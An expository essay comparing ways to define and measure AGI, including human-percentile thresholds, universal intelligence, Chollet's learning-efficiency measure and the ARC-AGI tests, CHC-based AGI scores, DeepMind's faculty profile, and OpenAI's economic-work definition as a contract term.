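This variation makes sense for predicting effects on work, because a translation program competes with translators, not the general public. But it is odd in a measure of general intelligence, because no one person would count as Competent on a list that included enough professions.

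It is also unclear who counts as skilled. For English writing, Morris and colleagues include everyone who is literate and fluent. For cooking, the skilled could be everyone who makes dinner or only professional chefs. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, although that level requires the 90th percentile of people who can draw. A system's rating can also change because the comparison group changes. If weaker translators leave the trade because of machine translation, the median skill of those who remain rises, and the same program drops down the scale.

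### Tools, time and colleagues

An AI system would find it much harder to outperform an accountant who has a spreadsheet than one who doesn't. Morris and colleagues left open whether people should have tools in such comparisons, and suggested that the answer may depend on the task. In their example, testers judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids, because those are the drivers it would replace.

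Burnell and colleagues' simpler rule is to give people the same instructions and tools as the system. This is fair, but it can make a test measure the wrong thing. For example, if both people and the system may search the internet, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching. Morris, Altman and colleagues mostly compare a model without tools to people without tools, and accept that this is a simplification.

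Time also complicates the comparison. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed alongside accuracy, because a system that needs six hours to fix a fault in a program is less useful than one that needs a minute. But giving people and machines equal time favours machines on tasks such as reading a thousand pages, and a company can run many copies of a system at once. A limit on cost may be fairer than a limit on hours when the purpose is to compare machines and people as workers.

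Access to colleagues receives less attention than access to tools, though most office work depends on it. For example, a new employee who doesn't know which supplier to pay asks somebody. Under the 2023 principles, knowing when to ask for help is one of the abilities a general system needs, so a test that forbids questions fails to measure part of what it should. But the test needs to limit the help available, or the system could ask a colleague to do the whole job.

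The right conditions for testing people depend on the purpose of the comparison. A test of whether a system could replace an accountant should let the accountant work as usual, with software, reference books and a phone, but a researcher studying memory or reasoning has a reason to take these away.

### One system, three levels

A hypothetical system illustrates how much the choice of threshold can change a system's label. Its scores are percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill.

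| Task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Solve competition mathematics problems | 99 |
| Write a program from a clear specification | 96 |
| Summarise a long court judgment | 94 |
| Translate a technical manual | 93 |
| Suggest a diagnosis from written case notes | 92 |
| Write an advertisement | 91 |
| Find the errors in a spreadsheet | 78 |
| Teach a beginner algebra | 66 |
| Manage a director's diary for a month | 55 |
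| Keep a small firm's books for a month | 22 |

The system reaches the 50th percentile on nine tasks and the 90th on six.

| Share of tasks required | At the 50th percentile | At the 90th percentile | Level on the 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most (at least six) | Passes, with nine | Passes, with six | Expert |
| Nine in ten | Passes, with nine | Fails, with six | Competent |
| Every task | Fails, with nine | Fails, with six | Emerging |

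The same system therefore counts as Expert AGI, Competent AGI or Emerging AGI depending on the percentage of tasks it must perform at a given level, which Morris and colleagues chose not to specify. Their paper uses both "most" and "a very high percentage," which would put the system on different levels.

The result under each rule depends on one score. When the tasks are ranked from best to worst, that is the sixth score (91) for "most," the ninth (55) for "nine in ten" and the tenth (22) for "every task." Raising the system's translation score from 93 to 99 would change none of the three results. But if its advertisement score fell from 91 to 89, the system would lose the Expert label under "most." A drop that small could be chance, because a language model can give very different results when it repeats a task. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the uncertainty around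 each score.

Changing the comparison group also changes the label, even if the system performs no better. Suppose one adult in ten can keep a firm's books. By the formula above, a system at the 22nd percentile of those people does better than about 92% of all adults. Compared with all adults, the system would reach the 50th percentile on every task, so it would pass a test that it fails when compared with skilled adults.

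### Why performance is uneven

Researchers call a system "jagged" if its strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from the usual human pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues propose measuring this by taking a model's score on each task, subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). They cap each result at 3 in either direction so that one very large strength doesn't outweigh everything else. The model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped results across tasks.

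They illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, the 2025 AIME mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics (human average 6.24) | Puzzles (human average 64.2%) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, or 1.99 deviations above | 41%, or 1.02 below | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, or 2.29 above | 75%, or 0.47 above | 0.91 |

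The newer model is better at both and less uneven, because it improved more on the puzzles. But the two columns compare it with different people. The AIME is an invitation-only contest for strong American school students, whom Morris, Altman and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle average doesn't come from experts. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME. Compared with them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and its index would be about 2 instead of 1.5. The choice of comparison group therefore affects jaggedness as well as level.

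A system may beat experts at mathematics and still do badly at office routines. One possible reason is that a computer can check many mathematical answers automatically, so developers can reward a model for correct ones millions of times. Office tasks such as keeping a director's diary have no answer key to check against. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that this kind of training may make models' abilities more uneven.

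Office work also depends on remembering what happened last week. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A bookkeeper with the same abilities could do the sums but would have to relearn each client's habits every day. Small errors also add up over long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, completes a hundred-step job without an error only 37% of the time.

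Percentiles can exaggerate the contrast between the tasks a system does well and those it does badly, because reaching a given percentile can require higher accuracy on an easy task than on a hard one. Experienced clerks file almost every document correctly, so a system that misfiles 3% of documents could rank below nearly all of them. Most mathematicians fail to solve very hard mathematics problems, so a system that solves a third of these problems could rank near the top.

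Larger models may not remove the unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of why people adopt AI, describes a system that has the correct answers at points scattered randomly along a line and estimates the answers between them. Scaling up adds points, which shrinks the gaps and improves average quality. But some gaps are always longer than others, and a user's question is more likely to land in a long one, just as a passenger who turns up at random is more likely to arrive during a long wait between buses. However many points there are, the gap around a random question is on average twice as long as the average gap, so users meet larger errors than the average gap would suggest. Real tasks don't lie along a line, so the model explains how unevenness could persist but doesn't prove that it will.

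A definition can rule out uneven performance. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a threshold for every family of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scores a system in each family by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. A system that misses the threshold in one family doesn't qualify, even if it is superhuman in all the others. The scheme's "AGI" level also requires the system to keep improving itself without help, which most definitions don't.

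"Most tasks" has the opposite weakness, since a system can fail at any task as long as it fails at few enough. One compromise is to require a few specific tasks, such as learning a new skill, and a large share of the rest. Another is to publish the system's full profile of scores next to the label. Morris and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers use a model's documentation to describe its mix of performance levels. A buyer who needs a bookkeeper would learn more from the score of 22 than from the label "Expert."

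*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws the more drastic conclusion that AGI has no clear finish line, because abilities arrive at different times, and that policy should depend on specific dangerous capabilities instead. The different arrival times don't quite rule out a clear finish line, since a definition that requires every task on a list is met when the system masters the last one. But the system may become dangerous or economically important long before then, which is a good reason not to wait for it to meet the definition.

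### Is human level arbitrary?

Goertzel thinks the human level is an arbitrary point on a longer scale. Majumdar goes further, calling human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison" that can't serve as a theoretical definition. He argues that even if people agreed on a human standard, matching it wouldn't show generality, because people are specialised too, as Goldfeder and colleagues also argue.

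Shah and colleagues give another reason to doubt that human-level ability is a special threshold. They see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI there, and they note that automating what people can already do, then running it faster and on a much larger scale, could produce results beyond anything humans accomplish. A system exactly as good as a person at every task would therefore be able to achieve more than a person in practice.

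These are good arguments against treating human level as a law of nature, but it is still a useful benchmark for some purposes. It matters to employers because their alternative to the machine is a human. Morris and colleagues expected that at the Expert level, more and more industries would reach a "substitution threshold," where machines replace human labour. Human level also matters for safety. Shah and colleagues warn that supervision becomes harder as a system's abilities exceed those of its supervisor, so the comparison group in that case is the supervisor rather than the average adult.

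There is no particular percentile at which systems start to replace workers, though. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems may work alongside people who cover their weak spots, while more even ones may have little effect on jobs until they become cheap enough, and then replace workers quickly. This is a hypothesis, but cost does matter. A publisher might replace a median translator with a system at the 30th percentile that costs a hundredth as much. A hospital might keep a radiologist even when a system performs better, because the law requires a doctor's signature.

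## Measuring abilities or learning instead of listing tasks

Any threshold based on percentiles, such as the 90th, needs a list of tasks, because a percentile ranks performance on a particular task. Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without such a list, mainly by scoring a system on every problem a computer could pose, measuring how efficiently it learns, or testing a few underlying abilities, as psychologists do with people.

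### Rewards in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter condensed dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," then expressed this definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well it is doing, and then acts again. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the game is the environment and the money is the reward. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to learn what to do from the rewards.

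An agent's universal intelligence is:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. Because it is an expectation, a lucky guess doesn't raise it.
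- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward people for following this principle. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

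A toy example with three environments shows how the formula works. The complexity values are invented, and chess would need far more than ten bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward for a chess program | Reward for a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for pressing the left button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pays for alternating between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
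| Pays for winning at chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.325** |

The learner scores over 300 times as much as the chess program, even though it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats them.

A company can build a program for each task on a published list, but nobody can build one for each environment in the formula's infinite set, so a high score requires an agent that can cope with problems its makers never considered. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition emphasises ability over adaptability, but an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can rarely earn much reward without adapting. They also call the definition infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment.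 That would be a serious objection if the definition set a pass mark, but Υ is a scale, and a system can be placed on it without reaching the top.

The preference for simplicity is more questionable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Because simpler environments get more weight, success with two buttons adds a lot to an agent's score, while success in a hospital or a law firm, which would take an enormous number of bits to describe, adds almost nothing.

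### Why nobody can calculate the score

Calculating an environment's complexity requires proving that a program is the shortest one that describes it. The obvious method is to run every shorter program and see what it produces, but some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore uncomputable, and so is Υ.

Legg and Hutter accept this, but argue that a definition differs from a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although any real test can check for only some patterns. Legg and Hutter suggest a practical test of intelligence that generates many environments at random and weights the results by complexity, perhaps using a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness later developed a test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence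 Measure* (2011).

The other problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose that on one machine the single bit 1 means "chess," and every other program is an ordinary program with a 0 in front. This machine is still a valid general-purpose computer. Chess now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2, while the two button games each become one bit longer, with weights of 1/8 and 1/16. The chess program's score rises to 0.5 and the learner's falls to about 0.16, although neither agent has changed.

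This reversal also occurs with more than three environments. On any reference machine, the weights of all environments add up to less than 1, and the extra 0 halves every weight except that of chess. An agent that earns no reward at chess therefore scores less than 0.5, however well it does everywhere else.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, cites earlier work to make the general point that any software agent can come out as optimal with the right reference machine. Legg and Hutter had admitted that rankings could change with the machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if people used only simple machines, which would rule out one with chess built in. But they conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to identify the simplest machine, so the choice still involves judgment.

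Because software's success depends on the hardware that runs it and on the world it acts in, including the people who decide what counts as success, Bennett thinks it is pointless to attribute intelligence to software alone. He calls this mistake "computational dualism," after Descartes's separation of mind and body. He prefers to compare whole systems, and counts one as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more.

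That comparison needs no weights, but it often can't rank two systems. The chess program and the simple learner each earn rewards that the other can't, so neither is more adaptable. The same is true of Ada, Ben and Cleo. Bennett's threshold for AGI, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, would leave many pairs of systems unranked for the same reason.

Universal intelligence is closer to the broad reading of ISO/IEC 22989 than to the strong one, since it covers a wide range of environments and isn't defined in terms of people. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would outscore some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The measure has no threshold, so a perfect calculation of Υ would rank two systems but wouldn't show whether either was AGI.

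### Efficiency at learning new skills

A program that has played ten million games of chess may play only as well as a person who has played a few thousand. A test of skill would give them the same score, but the person clearly learned faster. The AI researcher François Chollet made this difference central to his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of tests he created, quotes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks." The definition depends on several terms:

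- Skill is how well a system performs a particular task.
- The scope is the range of tasks on which somebody measures its learning.
- Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, such as instincts in an animal or rules that a programmer put in.
- Experience is the practice or data it gets while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from anything the system has practised.

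Chollet also gives a formula that, simplified, divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose three systems become equally good at the same card game. In arbitrary units, one starts with 1 unit of relevant knowledge and needs 4 units of practice, another starts with 1 and needs 49, and a third has 50 units built in and needs no practice. The first system used 5 units and the other two used 50 each, so the first is ten times as intelligent by this measure. It is debatable whether a language model's training counts as priors or experience when the model is given a new puzzle, but this barely affects the score because the formula adds the two together.

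Chollet's definition is meant to prevent developers from "buying" skill with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge. Developers can reach almost any level at a chosen task this way, but doing so is little evidence of how the system would handle a different one. At least in principle, Chollet's measure can distinguish a system that learned the tasks from one whose makers prepared it for each of them, which a list of tasks can't do.

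ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. Oddly, this excludes a system that can already do every human job but needed a million times as much practice as people do, and includes one that learns as efficiently as a person but hasn't learned anything yet. Voss, who wanted a system with the ability to learn anything, might accept both results. An employer probably wouldn't, because an experienced surgeon is more useful than a brilliant student who has never operated.

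*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, describes efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to it. That doubt seems right, because people also call someone intelligent for what they understand, regardless of how long it took them to understand it.

Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their argument is about efficiency in the physical resources used for thinking, whereas Chollet's main concern is how much a system has to be told or shown. On that question their views are closer than they sound, because an agent that learns slowly earns less reward in Legg and Hutter's environments.

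Bennett extends his criticism of Legg and Hutter to Chollet, because Chollet's formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the choice of reference machine. A possibly more serious practical problem is that comparing a machine's efficiency with a person's would require measuring what evolution has built into the human brain, which nobody knows how to do.

### How the ARC-AGI tests work

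Chollet's tests avoid the problem by controlling priors and experience instead of measuring them. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might turn the largest shape red and leave the others the same.

The design follows the definition closely. The puzzles need only knowledge that young children are supposed to have, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers and what symmetry looks like. They don't require language or school subjects, so the required priors are small and similar for everyone. Each puzzle has only a few examples, which limits experience. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret, so memorising answers helps little.

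ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder combinations of rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. Players must explore to find the goal, and their scores depend on how many actions they take compared with people. This scoring method is closer to Chollet's definition than a percentage of correct answers, because it counts some of the experience a player uses.

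The organisers can't control what a system learned before the test. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. Chollet warned that this kind of training can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to learn. A high score is therefore better evidence of efficient learning when the developer discloses how the system was trained.

The cost of running a system is easier to observe than its training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, which is a good reason to publish costs next to scores. But Chollet's formula doesn't measure the cost of solving a puzzle. If the price of computing halved, every system would become cheaper to run while still needing as many examples to learn.

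The survey also found that, as of March 2026, the leading approaches to one version of the test didn't work reliably on the next. This suggests that developers had partly solved a type of puzzle instead of the general problem of learning. If a test becomes easy while its successor remains hard, we can infer that neither covers all of human learning.

Defining AGI as matching human learning efficiency is closer to requiring every task a human can perform than to requiring a broad range of tasks. A system that learned everything as efficiently as people do could eventually do whatever they can, given the same practice and a suitable body. The ARC-AGI tests cover only a small part of what people can learn. They don't test whether a system can learn a language, a trade or how to deal with a difficult colleague.

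### The psychological model behind an AGI score

Psychologists have long inferred abilities from test scores instead of listing tasks. They give many people many short tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to know many facts, but vocabulary is less closely linked to rotating shapes in the mind, so psychologists infer that different abilities lie behind the scores. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as "constructs," which people have to infer because they can't observe them directly.

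The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges these abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues used the theory to define AGI in October 2025. They chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of an "AGI score." A score of 100% means that a system has the range and skill of a well-educated adult.

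| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
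| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a signal as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models. GPT-5 is now well behind the best systems, so its 57% score from 2025 can't show how close today's best systems are to AGI.

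The profile of scores across abilities is more informative than the total score. On memory retrieval, for instance, GPT-5 lost marks partly because it invented facts. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that there was no such campaign. Testing a system on a list of professional tasks might never reveal this weakness, because the system can often work around it by searching the internet.

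Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions." Another is to give a model a very long document with everything it needs to know about a project, because it can't remember the project from one day to the next. They argue that this is expensive and fails when a job takes weeks. But their own tests measure what a system can do, so a chatbot passes if it saves notes and uses them the next day to answer a question about the earlier conversation. Many people with poor memories use a diary in the same way. A fair objection is that notes often leave out what later turns out to matter, and a longer and more varied test would reveal this.

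*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, rates the psychological approach highly for breadth. Psychologists settled the structure of the abilities in advance, so a developer can't drop the ones its system lacks. But the breadth is across areas, and the definition, unlike Chollet's, doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. It also leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

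Legg and Hutter had raised a more basic objection in 2007. Intelligence tests are designed on the assumption that the test taker isn't a collection of programs written to answer test questions. That is true of people, but a computer might be such a collection, and it could get a respectable score while being almost useless at anything else.

The scores in the table support their worry. A short vocabulary test gives some evidence of a person's other abilities because human abilities tend to rise together. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. If the human pattern doesn't hold for machines, a good result on one test is much weaker evidence about abilities the tests leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by defining the tasks in general terms instead of relying on fixed sets of questions,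 and by telling evaluators to rephrase questions in case a model has seen them before. But graders then have to use their judgment, so two of them can give the same system different scores.

The definition is closer to requiring every human task than a broad range of them, because a system must master all ten abilities to reach 100%. But it does not cover every human task, since it leaves out physical skills and most specialist knowledge.

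### Averages that hide a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system with full marks in nine of the ten abilities and zero in memory storage would score 90%. A system with 70% in every ability would score 70%, but it might well be the better colleague because it would remember what people told it the day before. If the overall score were the lowest of the ten instead of the average, the first system would score 0% and the second 70%.

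In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) explores ways of combining scores that fall between the ordinary average and the minimum. Fourati uses the generalised mean, which raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives the weakest scores more influence, until the result approaches the minimum. Fourati also combines the results for every *p* from −1 to 1 into a single figure.

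| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Combined figure | 7% | 24% |

The average for GPT-5 is 58% here because Fourati used an earlier version of the scores.

The 16% is less meaningful than it looks. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number is used. Replacing GPT-5's zero with 1% would give a geometric mean of about 39%, even though a memory score of 1% is hardly better than zero. The combined figure has the same weakness because it includes the geometric mean and stricter rules.

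Fourati argues that the combined figure is more realistic than the average because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the model version. This is weak support because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, so there is no reason for it to match a score for general ability.

The stricter rules show where improvement would matter most. Fourati considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. The average would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. If a lack of memory holds back everything else a system does, the change in the geometric mean is a better guide to how much more useful the system would become.

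A minimum rule also has problems, because it ignores improvements in every ability except the weakest and depends on how people divide the abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated memory storage and retrieval as one ability, GPT-5's lowest score would have been 20% instead of 0%, and its average would have risen from 57% to 61%, with no change in the model.

A strict minimum can also exclude people who are plainly intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new conscious memories, yet he had an above-average IQ. Fourati points out that very uneven abilities usually come with serious impairment, and Molaison did need care for the rest of his life. His impairment did not make him unintelligent, so a minimum rule is better suited to judging whether a system can work independently than whether it is intelligent.

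### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, whose framework compares systems with a sample of adults, avoid the choice between an average and a minimum by reporting a profile. Their March 2026 paper lists eight basic faculties and two that combine the others:

- perception: taking in information through images, sound and text
- generation: producing text, speech and actions
- attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest
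- learning: acquiring knowledge and skills
- memory: keeping and recalling information
- reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition: knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches
- problem solving, which combines faculties to deal with problems in a particular field
- social cognition, which combines them to understand and respond to other people

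This list is broader than that of Hendrycks and colleagues in some ways. It treats metacognition, attention and social cognition as separate abilities, whereas the earlier framework spreads social skills across several abilities and doesn't score metacognition separately. But it doesn't list mathematics as a separate ability, as the earlier framework does. Burnell and colleagues criticise both Chollet's test and the AGI score for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people.

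Their procedure is to test the system on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to the human sample, and then plot where the system falls among the people. The tasks should be secret, varied in format and checked by an independent third party. Some should be easy for people but hard for machines.

The framework is so far only a plan for measuring AI systems, and the paper profiles only hypothetical ones. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Google announced the framework on 17 March 2026, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition to build the missing tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests.

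Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, has changed his approach. In 2007 he and Hutter called human intelligence tests highly anthropocentric and unlikely to be adequate for machines. But the two positions are compatible, because universal intelligence was meant to cover any possible agent, while the 2026 framework measures progress towards matching people.

Declaring a system AGI still requires a rule for judging its profile. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, which is close to a minimum rule. If the minimum were the median of the human sample, few people would meet it in all ten faculties. Only one person in 1,024 would do so if the faculties were unrelated. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one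 person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A system that passed would therefore have a more complete set of abilities than most people in the sample. This puts the framework near the strong reading for mental abilities, although it doesn't require the rarest human skills.

Whether such a system could do a job is a separate question. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in dealing with people, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links. They also recommend testing any system on the actual work before using it.

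## Defining AGI by economic work, and writing it into a contract

Anyone who mainly wants to know whether a system can do people's jobs could define AGI by that work and ignore the system's mental abilities. The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition needs no theory of intelligence, and it concerns something workers, investors and governments all care about. AGI was also a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft for almost seven years, and billions of dollars depended on it.

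### The conditions in OpenAI's charter

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs someone to check every step, but the charter doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. In March 2019, two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, used the looser phrase "automated systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*. A bottling line is automated, but few people would call it autonomous, because it makes no decisions.

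The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural, so a collection of specialist programs might qualify together even if none could do most work alone. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft refers to "a highly autonomous system," which suggests that a single system must be able to do that work alone.

"Outperform" means doing better than people, so a system that exactly equalled them at every job would not qualify. It is unclear whether a system outperforms people if it does equally good work for less money, such as a program that keeps accounts as well as a bookkeeper for a tenth of the cost.

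"Economically valuable work" doesn't exclude physical work. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do from home make up less than half of both employment and wages in the United States, so if work is counted by whole jobs, a system limited to remote work couldn't do "most" of it there. The phrase might also cover unpaid work that has economic value, such as looking after a relative.

The charter doesn't specify which year's work counts either, and machines change what people do for a living. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and machines now outperform people at nearly all of that work. If the work of 1800 were the standard, farm machinery would have met much of the definition long ago, except that it needs drivers. A test based on current wages has a similar problem. If AI makes bookkeeping almost free, bookkeepers' share of total wages shrinks, so automating bookkeeping counts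 for less.

OpenAI also defines AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." A system could meet this definition without being any use to a builder.

### What "most" counts

The charter doesn't specify whether "most" means more than half of all occupations, workers, hours or wages. In an imaginary town with 100 workers, an AI outperforms people in the three desk jobs but in none of the others.

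| Job | Workers | Hours a week | Pay a week | Does the AI outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 10 | 400 | $24,000 | Yes |
| Programmer | 10 | 400 | $32,000 | Yes |
| Telephone support (part-time) | 35 | 700 | $14,000 | Yes |
| Builder | 15 | 600 | $18,000 | No |
| Carer | 20 | 800 | $16,000 | No |
| Driver | 5 | 200 | $5,000 | No |
| Cleaner | 5 | 200 | $3,000 | No |
| **Total** | **100** | **3,300** | **$112,000** | |

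| What "most" counts | The AI's share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 3 of 7, or 43% | Not AGI |
| Workers | 55% | AGI |
| Hours | 45% | Not AGI |
| Wages | 62.5% | AGI |

If physical work doesn't count, only the desk jobs remain and the AI passes every version of the test. Dividing jobs into tasks can also change the result. Suppose builders and carers spend a fifth of their time on paperwork that the AI does better than they do. Counting those 280 hours raises the AI's share of hours from 45% to 54%, so it passes the test based on hours too.

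Wages are probably the easiest of these measures for AI to satisfy. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, on features that should make them easier or harder to automate, such as how much data exists about a task and how much it relies on know-how that people can't put into words. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed occupations, while maintenance, farming and construction were the least, and exposure tended to rise with pay. The index is a prediction from theory, not a test of any AI system. But if it is roughly right, a system will be able to do the jobs that earn most of the wages before it can do most workers' jobs.

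### Getting a job and making a million

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, had proposed an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). The test was whether machines can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The AI in the invented town would score at least three out of seven. Using a fraction avoids the argument over whether 49% and 51% are really different, and "acceptably" is a lower standard than "outperform."

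Nilsson wanted engineers to build systems that people could teach, much as they train a new employee, rather than a separate machine for each job. But the fraction of jobs that machines can do doesn't measure whether they can be taught, because a large enough collection of purpose-built programs would also score well.

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to find out what sells, design a product, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing, so the test covers planning and persuasion as well as knowledge. Suleyman called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence," which he saw as a stage before AGI.

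A single success would be weak evidence of ability. Someone who stakes $100,000 on a fair bet that pays ten times the stake will win one time in ten, and if ten people do so separately, there is a 65% chance that at least one will win. A risky choice of product could also succeed by luck. The result also depends on competitors, because a thousand sellers using the same AI can't all multiply their money by ten. A fairer version would run the test many times and compare the results with those of human traders who had the same budget.

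### How AGI became a contract term

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. When OpenAI announced the partnership that July, it said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page document used the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word.

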